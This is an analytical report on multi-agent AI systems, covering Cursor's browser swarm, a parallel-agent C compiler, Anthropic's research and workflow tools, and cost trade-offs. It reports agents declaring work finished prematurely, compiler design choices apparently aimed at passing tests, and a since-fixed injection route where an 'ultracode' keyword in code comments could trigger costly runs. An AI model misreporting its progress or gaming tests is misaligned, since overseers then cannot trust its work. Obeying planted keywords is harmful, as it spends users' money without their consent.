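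Lin then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. The harness could now build a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, but Lin judged that one agent would take far too long to build a complete one. Lin therefore used a team mainly for speed. The change of model makes it hard to tell how much of the later progress came from the team designs.

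The first team had about 20 equal agents and no leader. Each agent read a shared file that listed what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice. An agent had to lock the file before editing it, and the others had to wait until it released the lock. Agents held locks for too long, did not release them, failed while holding them, or edited the file without one. Twenty agents did the work of two or three according to Lin's January post, and of one to three according to the February post.

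A lock puts a ceiling on a team's speed. If an agent needs the lock for a fraction *s* of the time that a task takes, and only one agent can hold it at a time, then

maximum team speed = 1/*s* times the speed of one agent

If a team works no faster than three agents, the reason may therefore be that each agent holds the lock for a third of its working time. In that case, a hundred agents would be no faster than twenty.

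Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that let any agent read the file at any time and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts. They worked for long periods without bringing the browser much closer to completion.

### Planners and workers

Cursor's next design gave agents different roles. A planner set out the approach and what the team had to produce. An executor was responsible for the plan and assigned tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether the team should do another round.

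This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up the others. If nineteen workers finish in ten minutes and the twentieth takes an hour, the nineteen sit idle for fifty minutes. The planner also made the whole plan in advance, so workers that went in the wrong direction often kept going until the next round.

Cursor responded by removing the separate planner and letting the executor plan as it went, without waiting for every worker. It also removed the judge, because agents seemed reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do. The executor now had to plan, explore the code, do research, start workers, check on them, review their code, make edits, merge the results and decide when the project was done. It paused at random, refused to hand out more than a few narrow tasks, wrote code itself and declared the project finished too early.

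Lin's explanation is that the executor had too many jobs. That is plausible, but Cursor had also just removed the judge, whose job had been to catch premature claims of success.

The final design completely separates planning from coding. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers.

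### How a handoff travels

The browser is called FastRender. Lin showed part of the system at work to the independent researcher Simon Willison, who describes it in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). One group of agents was building the part of the browser that styles web pages. The group had nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. One planner was responsible for matching style rules to page elements quickly.

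Suppose this planner asks for a faster way to look up rules. A worker picks up the task, changes its own copy of the code and adds the changes to the shared version. It then writes a single report, the handoff, covering what it did, any concerns, where it departed from the task and what it learned. The harness sends the handoff to the planner as a new message. The planner fetches the latest code and can issue more tasks, even if it had considered its part finished. Subplanners report to the planners above them in the same way, so news of a problem can reach the root planner without every agent having to read it.

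Organizing agents in a tree greatly reduces communication. Cursor ran about 300 agents on each machine. With 300 agents, 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs could exchange messages, but a tree connects all the agents with 299 links.

The drawback is that workers under different planners can learn about each other only from the code or from their planners. Lin recalled that one agent needed a JavaScript engine before other agents had finished writing the project's own, so it added an existing engine, QuickJS, as a stopgap, leaving the project with two engines.

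At its peak, the system ran about 2,000 agents across several machines. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not redirect it. The longest run lasted about a week.

### Speed instead of correct commits

An earlier version of the system had an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all the workers' changes and merged them. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, changes piled up. At 1,000 commits an hour, the integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each. Lin tried different prompts, then removed the integrator, since the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Centralized teams in the Google and MIT comparison lost track of established facts less often than other designs, but their orchestrators had only three subagents to check.

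Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be completely correct. Under the old rule, one typo could stop the whole project, because every agent that fetched the shared code ran into the same error. Many agents would then try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. After the change, a worker could continue its own task and leave a small error for another agent to fix.

Lin says that the error rate stayed small and constant. A simple formula shows how this is possible:

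average number of open errors = errors introduced per hour × average hours to fix one

In a hypothetical project, agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 1% of commits introduce an error, and each error lasts six minutes. That is 10 new errors an hour, each open for 0.1 hours, so one error is open on average. The average stays at one as long as agents keep fixing errors that quickly. But if errors arise independently, the code is still broken about 63% of the time. With an average of ten open errors, it is broken almost all the time.

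The system therefore needs a final repair pass, in which an agent takes a snapshot of the code and fixes it before release. It also uses extra computation when several agents change the same file.

In return, the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour during a week-long run with 10 million tool calls. The average was much lower. Willison reports nearly 30,000 commits in the project, which is fewer than 180 an hour even if the agents made them all that week. Lin gives no speed for the system with the integrator and the strict rule, so we can't tell how much Cursor gained by removing them.

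### What outsiders found in the browser

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build it and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes reported that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly and that recent changes had gone into the project despite failing automatic checks. Cursor had not provided build instructions or a known working version.

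Lin replied that the harness sometimes left the code incomplete for a while before getting it working again, and that this had happened at the time of the announcement. Lin also uploaded a newer version that fixed the build.

A hundred commits is six minutes of work at Cursor's peak rate and a little over half an hour at its average rate, so the test doesn't confirm embedding-shapes' suspicion that the browser never worked. But it does conflict with Lin's statement to Willison that agents fixed such errors "after a few commits". Cursor also seems to have published the code without the repair pass that its design calls for.

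Willison built the newer version on 19 January. In a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison reported getting a working browser window. Google's home page and Willison's own site were legible and looked mostly correct, though a huge plus sign appeared near Google's search button. When Lin demonstrated the browser three days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript didn't work because an agent had disabled it while others were still writing the engine.

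Critics also questioned Cursor's description of the browser as built "from scratch". The browser used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, and Taffy, a library that calculates certain page layouts. Willison took the obvious display faults as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing engine. Lin conceded that the agents should have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and blamed instructions that never said which libraries they could use. But Lin denied that the agents had only combined other people's code, pointing to the page layout, text and JavaScript systems they were writing. A later run banned specific libraries.

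The criticism of the code's quality is harder to answer. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. It estimated that a change would take about four times as long as in a system rated 4. The architecture scored 2.1 because its parts depended too heavily on each other. The firm sells the tool that produced these ratings, but Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo and has no such tool to sell, reached a similar view. He called the code "a tangle of spaghetti", as Research & Development World reported, and argued that people need to be involved at every level of the design.

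Software Improvement Group also estimates that writing this much code would take people 110 person-years. That figure depends on the amount of code, so duplicated and unnecessary code inflates it. The firm cites an estimate that the agents used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

Cursor never intended people to use the browser. Jonas Nelle, another engineer there, told Fortune that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The project showed that hundreds of agents could keep extending a program for a week without it collapsing, but the resulting software had little value for the money.

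The same critic, embedding-shapes, then spent three days directing a single agent that wrote a basic browser, Willison reported later that January. The browser has 20,000 lines of code and uses no outside libraries for Rust, the programming language of both browsers. It was less ambitious and a person guided the agent throughout, so the comparison isn't a fair test of one agent against many. But it does suggest that building a browser that displays simple pages doesn't require many agents.

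### Some of the checking returns

In July 2026, Cursor tested the browser system against a successor. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how both systems had to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet or the original code. Each system's score was the share of millions of database queries it answered correctly in a test the agents didn't know about.

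With Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours, 34 times the browser project's peak rate. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and Cursor paused the run. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts. Planner agents that had no information about each other had built three separate packages for the same database language.

This casts doubt on an earlier explanation of the browser's success. In January, Lin told Willison that most commits caused no conflicts because the planners divided the work so well, but the same planning system failed badly with another project and another model. The comparison also shows that commits per hour is a poor measure of useful work, since the new system made about one seventieth as many commits as the old one but scored 80% within four hours.

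The new system restores some of the central checking that Cursor had removed. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, and several reviewers examine the work, some with the worker's full history and others with only the code. Planners record design decisions in shared documents. If a file grows too large, the system blocks changes to it until another agent splits it. The old integrator had to handle every change, but the new merge agent is needed only when two changes conflict, so it is less likely to delay the other agents.

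After four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85% with four combinations of models, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. It later reached 100% with all four. It also wrote much less code. With Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, both systems eventually passed the whole test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

It is hard to generalize from these results because Lin describes only one run of each system per combination, and the new system differed from the old one in so many ways that nobody can tell which changes helped. Cursor had also planned to use a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but left it out because it went into "runaway spirals" and there was no time to adjust the prompts.

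Costs varied much more than scores did, according to Lin and to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

| Planner | Worker | Cost of the SQLite run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

The workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the cheapest run. Lin concludes that a large project needs an expensive model mainly for planning. But in the small Google and MIT experiment with mixed teams, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. Cursor never tried a cheap planner with expensive workers, so its results can't settle the disagreement.

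Running agents in parallel is now a prominent part of Grok Build. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) calls verification the biggest bottleneck in this kind of development, which fits with Cursor bringing reviewers back into its own system.

### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

Carlini's project, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), had a much simpler design. It used 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6, with none in charge of the others. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session as soon as the last one ended. In the prompt, Carlini told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and decide what to do next. The agent usually chose whatever seemed the most obvious next problem.

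An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged the other agents' changes into its own, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

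The agents could run commands without approval, but each ran in a container, an isolated environment on the computer, with no internet access. One agent accidentally shut down its own loop.

Carlini spent most of the effort on tests, because an unsupervised agent would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Existing test suites for C compilers contain many separate cases, so each agent could pick a different failing test. The tests printed only a few lines to save space in the agents' context windows. A fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of the cases, with a different sample for each agent, so the agents together still covered all of them.

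Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on commits. Cursor had relaxed its checks to keep hundreds of agents moving. With 16 agents, the delay from a strict check is much smaller, though Carlini doesn't report how long agents waited.

The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

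Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. When each attempt halves the number of suspect files, ten attempts are enough to find one bad file among 1,000. Since each agent started with different files, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. They needed another technique for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

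The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust code. It can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for three families of processors, and it can also compile large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

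Carlini acknowledges several limits in the compiler. It needs GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit on Linux is 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's. It can't build every project, and its most optimised output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

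In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who built the widely used Clang compiler, reviewed the agents' code. Lattner considers it a competent textbook design, like the early work of a strong team of undergraduates. But some design choices seem aimed at passing the tests, and Lattner doubts that the compiler will work well on other code. The carefully chosen tests that gave the agents direction also seem to have shaped what they neglected.

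Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access and the code uses only Rust's standard library. Lattner argues that the model had learned from GCC and LLVM, another established compiler project, and had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't object to this, having learned from GCC too, but it weakens the claim to independence.

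### Why did claiming tasks work for the compiler?

The lock itself may be part of the answer. At Cursor, agents had to wait for the same file whichever task they wanted. In Carlini's system, agents that wanted different tasks never had to wait for each other, and an abandoned claim blocked only one task. This difference could explain why Cursor's team was so slow, but not why its agents still avoided difficult work after Cursor removed the lock.

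The number of agents probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because Cursor's failed team had about 20 and Carlini's had 16. It is unclear whether Carlini's method would work with 300.

The best clue comes from the kernel, where progress stopped when the agents faced one large problem and resumed when the GCC test divided it, even though the model, the agents and the way of claiming tasks stayed the same. So claiming tasks seems to work when the project already consists of separate tasks with clear results. A browser also has detailed specifications, and Cursor's agents could compare screenshots with correct images. But an image that looks wrong doesn't necessarily lead to a separate, well-defined task the way a failed compiler test does.

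*When Parallelism Pays Off* puts this trade-off into a formula. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) treat a software project as a network of files and estimate the cost of a particular division of the work as

*T* = *W* + *α* × *C*

*W* is the time taken by the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. *C* is the total strength of the connections between files that different agents handle, and *α* sets the penalty for those connections. Dividing the work more finely usually lowers *W* and raises *C*. Separate compiler tests have a low *C*, so more agents help. When 16 agents all work on the same kernel bug, *W* doesn't fall.

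They tested the idea on 28 small projects. On the larger ones, dividing files among parallel agents without regard to how the files were connected was 1.56 times as fast as working in sequence but cost 60% more. Keeping closely connected files together was 2.1 times as fast and 35% cheaper, and the code passed more tests. Claude Code's own agent teams were the fastest but produced worse code than the sequential version.

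Even a good system for claiming tasks can't prevent every conflict. Suppose one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants an option to sort it in reverse. These are different tasks, so two agents can claim them without conflict, but both have to change the same line. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 85 pairs of tasks like this. A single agent given both tasks succeeded on 62% of the pairs, while two agents working in parallel, each with one task, succeeded on 16%. Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Some agents read their messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

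When the single agent could use the tests to correct its work, its success rate rose from 62% to 98%. This supports Carlini's emphasis on tests, although knowing the overall goal also gave all of Carlini's agents an advantage over the parallel pairs.

We can't tell from this evidence how much the tests contributed and how much the model did. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project, and the compiler that Opus 4.5 built could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Cursor's team of equals ran on older OpenAI models and might have done better with Opus 4.6. The type of software also matters, and Lattner points out that compilers are unusually suitable for agents because they have a well-known structure and clear measures of success.

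Carlini's team of agents also had more central direction than its design suggests. Carlini watched for mistakes, wrote new tests in response, devised the GCC method when the agents got stuck, and gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or improving the compiler's speed. A person was therefore doing some of the work that Cursor gave to planners, while Cursor's week-long run had no one to redirect it.

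A fairer test would compare a team whose agents claim their own tasks with one led by planners, giving both the same project, model, checks and amount of human help. Neither Lin nor Carlini reports such a comparison. Cursor's SQLite experiment came closest to holding the other conditions fixed, but both systems it compared had planners.

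## Research systems and plans written as code

Agents that write one program together can break each other's work, as happened at Cursor and in Carlini's project. Agents that only look things up don't have this problem, so research is one of the easier jobs to divide. In June 2025, Anthropic described the team of agents behind the Research feature of its Claude assistant. A day earlier, the coding company Cognition had published an argument against building such teams. Both companies have since changed their designs, and Anthropic now lets its model write code that coordinates a large team of agents.

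### How the research system works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system with a lead agent, a varying number of subagents and a separate agent for citations. If a user asks which companies were building AI agents in 2025, the lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then starts typically three to five subagents at once and gives each a different part of the question.

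Each subagent searches the web, judges the results, searches again to fill gaps and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and either orders more research or stops. Finally, the citation agent reads the report and the collected documents to find where citations belong and which source supports each claim.

The subagents' work depends heavily on the instructions that the lead agent writes. In early versions, the lead agent might tell them to "research the semiconductor shortage" and nothing more. One subagent then studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic changed the lead agent's prompt so that it gives each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

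The early system also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic again addressed this with a prompt, suggesting one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison and more than ten for complex research. The model can still use different numbers.

Human testers found that the agents preferred content farms, sites that publish cheap articles designed to rank well in search engines, to better sources such as academic papers. The automatic tests had missed this. A citation agent can't solve the problem, because it can cite a bad source accurately. Anthropic added advice to the prompts on how to judge sources, which helped.

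### More agents or more searching?

In Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

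Anthropic doesn't give the two scores behind the 90.2% or say how many questions the test had. If the figure is a relative gain, the single agent earned at most 1 / 1.902, or about 53%, of the available points, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The team also searches much more. In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. By those averages, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent.

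Anthropic also studied what determines success on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

This doesn't mean that extra tokens produced 80% of the team's gain, because the two figures come from different tests and explained variance only measures how closely token use and performance moved together. Separating the effect of extra tokens from the effect of using a team would require testing a single agent with nearly four times its usual token budget, and Anthropic reports no such test. Tran and Kiela's tests with equal budgets don't settle this either, because their models didn't have to search for anything.

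In a newer test, a single agent answered more questions correctly when it was allowed to search more. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, tested Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp with different search budgets. The agent answered 35.8% of questions correctly with one round of searching, 66.5% with five rounds and 89.0% with 25, a relative gain of 149% from the smallest budget to the largest.

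In 2025, though, adding agents was a practical way to use more tokens, because a single agent's context window fills up. Running subagents in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

That speed was limited because the lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish, as Cursor's planners once waited for their slowest worker. Later systems let the lead agent keep working while the subagents ran. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic reported that a team built on its Mythos 5 model scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, and the best of the designs it tried was one where the lead agent didn't have to wait for subagents. The largest time savings came on questions that earlier Claude models had found hard.

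### Cognition's objection

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, gives the example of copying Flappy Bird, a simple game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one subagent to build the background and another to build the bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario, while the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Whoever combines the parts must then correct both misunderstandings.

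Sending the user's original request to both subagents doesn't fully solve this problem. In a real product, the orchestrator may have had a long conversation with the user and read many files before dividing the task, and any detail in them could change what the request means. Yan therefore argues that agents should share their full histories.

Even then, subagents working at the same time can't see each other's work, so they may choose different visual styles that nobody specified. Every action involves small decisions like this, and the result is bad when they conflict. Yan concludes that developers should by default use one agent that does everything in sequence, and suggests adding a second model to condense the history for very long jobs.

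The argument is convincing for jobs like the game, although Yan offers no measurements. Mediratta and colleagues later found the same weakness when two agents had to change the same lines of code. The proposed solution has a milder form of the problem, because an agent working from a condensed history also has only part of the context. Yan admits that condensing it well is hard.

The objection applies much less to research. If two subagents report different revenue figures for a company, the lead agent can see the disagreement and ask for another search. The reports don't have to fit together the way a bird and a game do. Yan noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already used its subagents mostly to answer questions and didn't let them write code in parallel.

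Ten months later, Yan revised the advice in *Multi-Agents* (2026). Cognition now uses several agents on one task, but usually only one of them makes changes. In its most successful design, one agent writes code and another reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe, such as security holes or errors in logic. Yan doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

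The reviewer works best when it has not seen the conversation that led to the code, contrary to the 2025 advice to share everything. Yan gives two reasons. Models make worse decisions when their context is long, and the reviewer starts with a short one. A reviewer without the user's instructions can also flag problems with them, such as a request for something insecure. The coding agent, which has the instructions, then decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Shared context therefore seems to matter more for agents whose work must fit together than for an agent whose job is to find faults.

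Cognition also lets a manager agent split a large job among other Devins. This goes beyond the rule of one writer, and it took more work than the company expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions without enough context about the code, and acted as if the other agents had the same information they did. Agents also failed to pass on discoveries that mattered to the rest of the team. Yan still regards large groups of agents that negotiate freely as "mostly a distraction".

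### Cheap readers and an expensive planner

By 2026, companies were using teams of agents to save money as well as to get better answers. A research agent spends most of its tokens on reading, which a cheap model can often do well enough. An expensive model can plan the search and write the answer without opening any web pages itself.

Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp with Claude Fable 5 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 5 as the workers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that this combination reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. Claude Fast, which sells add-ons for Claude Code, gives the underlying figures in *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration* and attributes them to Anthropic.

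| | Correct answers | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 90.8% | $40.56 | $44.67 |
| Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 workers | 86.8% | $18.53 | $21.35 |

The team is better value for most purposes. Fable 5 alone costs $22.03 more per question and answers four more questions in every hundred correctly, so each additional correct answer costs about $550 ($22.03 / 0.04). That could be worth paying for a legal or medical question, but not for most web searches.

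The advantage disappeared on an easier set of BrowseComp questions, where Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic, found that adding Sonnet 5 workers raised the cost by 60% without improving the results, according to Claude Fast. Each question in the easier set required reading about 370,000 tokens, compared with about 31 million in the full test.

Claude Fast explains the reversal by the price of handing over work. At the prices of July 2026, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and Sonnet 5 cost $2 and $10. If the orchestrator writes a brief of 2,000 tokens and the worker returns a report of the same length, each text costs money twice, once for the model that writes it and once for the model that reads it:

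$0.10 + $0.004 + $0.02 + $0.02 = $0.144

Each million tokens that the worker reads in the orchestrator's place saves $8, so the handover pays for itself after about 18,000 tokens.

By that arithmetic, though, delegation should have saved money on the easier questions too, since 370,000 tokens is about 20 times the break-even point. Caching probably explains why it didn't. Anthropic charges only a tenth of the normal price for text that the model has recently processed, such as the history that an agent resends in every round. Most of the text read in the full test must have been cached, because 31 million tokens would have cost $310 at Fable 5's normal price, rather than $40.56. At the cached prices, having Sonnet 5 read 370,000 tokens saves only about 30 cents, which two handovers would use up. Workers may also read the same pages, and each new worker starts without a cache.

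Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a newer model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, while Sonnet 5 still costs $2 and $10, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*. At these prices, the same handover costs 12 cents, and the worker has to read 20,000 tokens before the handover saves money.

Switching to a cheaper single model can save more money than using any team. In OpenRouter's test, Opus 5 scored 89.0% at $0.99 per question, about a fortieth of what Fable 5 cost alone. The tests used different search tools and limits, so the real difference may be far smaller. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5 did. A company should therefore at least try Opus 5 alone before building a team around a more expensive model.

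*Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), an Anthropic guide, reports a more detailed comparison on a single research question. The agents had to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for each of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, using the parks' official pages. The Fable 5 coordinator had no search tools, and the Sonnet 5 workers could only search and read the web. The team was about 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster than Fable 5 alone.

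That result depends on how carefully the single agent has to work. Abrams told it to verify every fact from two sources and to audit its own answer. Without those instructions, it read one source per fact and cost less than the team. Abrams reasonably considers this a worse product, but some buyers would be happy with it. Dividing the work among more workers with narrower tasks also raised the total cost, because each new worker adds a fixed starting cost.

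Both designs listed the ten parks from memory and wrongly included Kings Canyon, the twelfth largest, instead of Great Smoky Mountains. They verified all 20 facts, but neither asked a worker to check the list. An error in the orchestrator's plan can therefore go uncorrected even when every worker does its job perfectly.

Neither Abrams nor Claude Fast reports how well a single Sonnet 5 agent would have done. If it came close to the team's results, the savings would come from the cheaper model, and the expensive orchestrator would add little.

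Anthropic also recommends the reverse, where the cheap model does the work and calls the expensive one for guidance. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software tasks, Sonnet 5 called Fable 5 about once per task and reached 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost, according to The Decoder. Cognition had tried a similar design with its own SWE-1.5, but Yan reports that the model was too weak to detect when it needed help.

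The timing of the advice may also matter. In another of Martin's experiments, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5's help achieved about 90% of the improvement that Fable 5 made alone, at 34% of the token cost. Fable 5's initial ranking of ideas was misleading, since the ideas it ranked highly tended to do badly. It helped by interrupting Sonnet 5 and getting it to reconsider, because Sonnet 5 otherwise kept making small improvements to one approach. This is one engineer's result, but it is evidence against using the expensive model only for the opening plan.

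### A script that runs the agents

In all these teams, a model decides what happens next while the work is under way. That becomes difficult with hundreds of agents, because every report takes up space in the orchestrator's context window. In late May 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Code another option, dynamic workflows. The model writes a short program that specifies which agents run, in what order, and where their results go. Separate software then runs the program. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as the model writing its own harness.

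GitHub Copilot, another coding tool, adopted the design in October 2026. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, also copied it. In *Dynamic Workflow*, Teknium says the important part is moving the plan and the intermediate results out of the context window, rather than running more agents.

Claude Code offers two other ways to use several agents. Claude can start subagents for parts of a task, or a lead agent can supervise an agent team, in which each teammate is a complete Claude Code session. Agentic AI's *Claude orchestration guide* suggests three to five teammates for most jobs and warns against letting them edit the same files. Claude Fast cites Anthropic's estimate that an agent team uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when the teammates plan before they act.

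Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* compares the three.

| | Subagents | Agent team | Dynamic workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the next step | Claude, turn by turn | The lead agent, turn by turn | The script |
| Where results are kept | Claude's context window | A shared task list | Variables in the script |
| Usual scale | A few tasks per turn | A handful of long-running sessions | Dozens to hundreds of agents |
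| After an interruption | The turn starts again | Teammates keep running | The run can resume in the same session |

A dynamic workflow counts as a workflow under the test of what controls the next action during a run, even though a model designed it. Each agent inside it still chooses its own steps.

Anthropic's documentation includes a small script that looks for security faults in a website's code. It checks whether every route handler, the code that answers a particular kind of request, first makes sure that the user has logged in. The script has three steps:

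1. One agent lists all the files in the folder and returns the list in a fixed format.
2. The script starts one agent for each file, with the same instruction each time and only the file name changed.
3. The script collects the reports, removes any empty ones and returns the rest to Claude.

Suppose the folder has 40 files, and five of them lack the login check. The script will start 41 agents and run up to 16 at once by default. If the user saves the script and runs it again next month, it will follow the same three steps with the same instructions. Claude can't stop after file 25 and report that the audit is finished, as Cursor's early agents did with the browser.

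The agents' judgment can still vary. If each agent has a 90% chance of noticing a missing check, independently of the others, a run has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding all five. One run might find four, and the next a different four. If two agents examined every file, the chance of finding all five would rise to 95% (0.99⁵), provided that they don't tend to overlook the same faults. This takes only a small change to the script, which then applies to every file on every run.

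A script also repeats any mistakes in its design. If the first agent leaves a file off its list, no other agent will look at it. If an agent fails completely, its result is empty, and the third step removes it without reporting the failure. Claude would then receive 39 reports, with no indication that one file had gone unchecked. One more line of code could catch this by comparing the number of reports with the number of files.

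Even the sequence of steps can vary between runs. A script can tell agents to keep fixing errors until a test passes, so one run may take three rounds and another seven. Unless the user saves the script, Claude may also write a different one for the same request.

Anthropic tries to make runs repeatable. The script can't use random numbers or read the clock, so a run that resumes after an interruption makes the same calls as before. Agents that had already finished return their saved results, unless they started after an agent that failed. If four agents start in the order A, B, C and D, and B fails, the resumed run reuses A's result but runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had finished.

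The software also enforces a limit of 1,000 agents per run, whereas the numbers in the 2025 research prompt were only suggestions. A lower target, fewer than ten agents by default on most plans, is only advice to the model. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that the plan "stays on track no matter how big the task gets". The script does keep the steps in order, but it does so even when the plan is bad.

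Users can read the script before it runs, which is easier than following hundreds of agents as they work. Depending on the user's settings, Claude Code asks for approval before every run, only before the first one, or never. Once a run has started, the user can stop it but can't give it new instructions, so anyone who wants to approve the results of one stage before the next begins has to make each stage a separate workflow.

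Approving a script doesn't give its agents wider access, because their actions go through the same permission checks as any others in the session. But in earlier versions of Claude Code, an outsider could have started a large run at the user's expense. A user can type "ultracode" in a request to have Claude write a workflow, and the software used to respond to that word even in comments on proposed code changes that Claude Code had passed into the conversation. It now accepts the keyword only in prompts that the user types.

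## Shopping and merchant assistants: one agent inside fixed limits

A dynamic workflow puts the plan in program code and starts many agents to carry it out. For online shops, Anthropic recommends nearly the reverse, with one agent deciding how to help and ordinary software limiting what it can change. In September 2026, the company published a free blueprint with working code for two such agents. The shopping agent serves customers, and the merchant agent helps the people who run the shop. In both, the model does the planning, and nearly all the structure is in the approvals and permissions.

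### One loop with skills

*A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes a design in which both agents run in the standard loop of model calls and tool calls. No router sorts the customer's messages first, and there are no specialist agents for returns, deliveries or product advice. Instead, the one agent learns from skills how the shop handles all of these subjects.

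A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of job, with a name and a short description at the top. According to 01.me (2025), a write-up of talks by Anthropic's staff, the agent starts with only the names and descriptions in its prompt and reads the full text when a task needs it. The shopping agent has five skills, covering product search, research before a purchase, planning for a goal such as a trip, customer care, and memory.

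Opening a skill takes a round of the loop, so Shazal and Koen suggest putting anything relevant to a third or more of the traffic straight into the standing prompt. Basic product search belongs there because nearly every customer uses it. Safety rules and facts such as a customer's allergies also belong there, however rarely they matter, presumably because the agent might not open the right skill in time.

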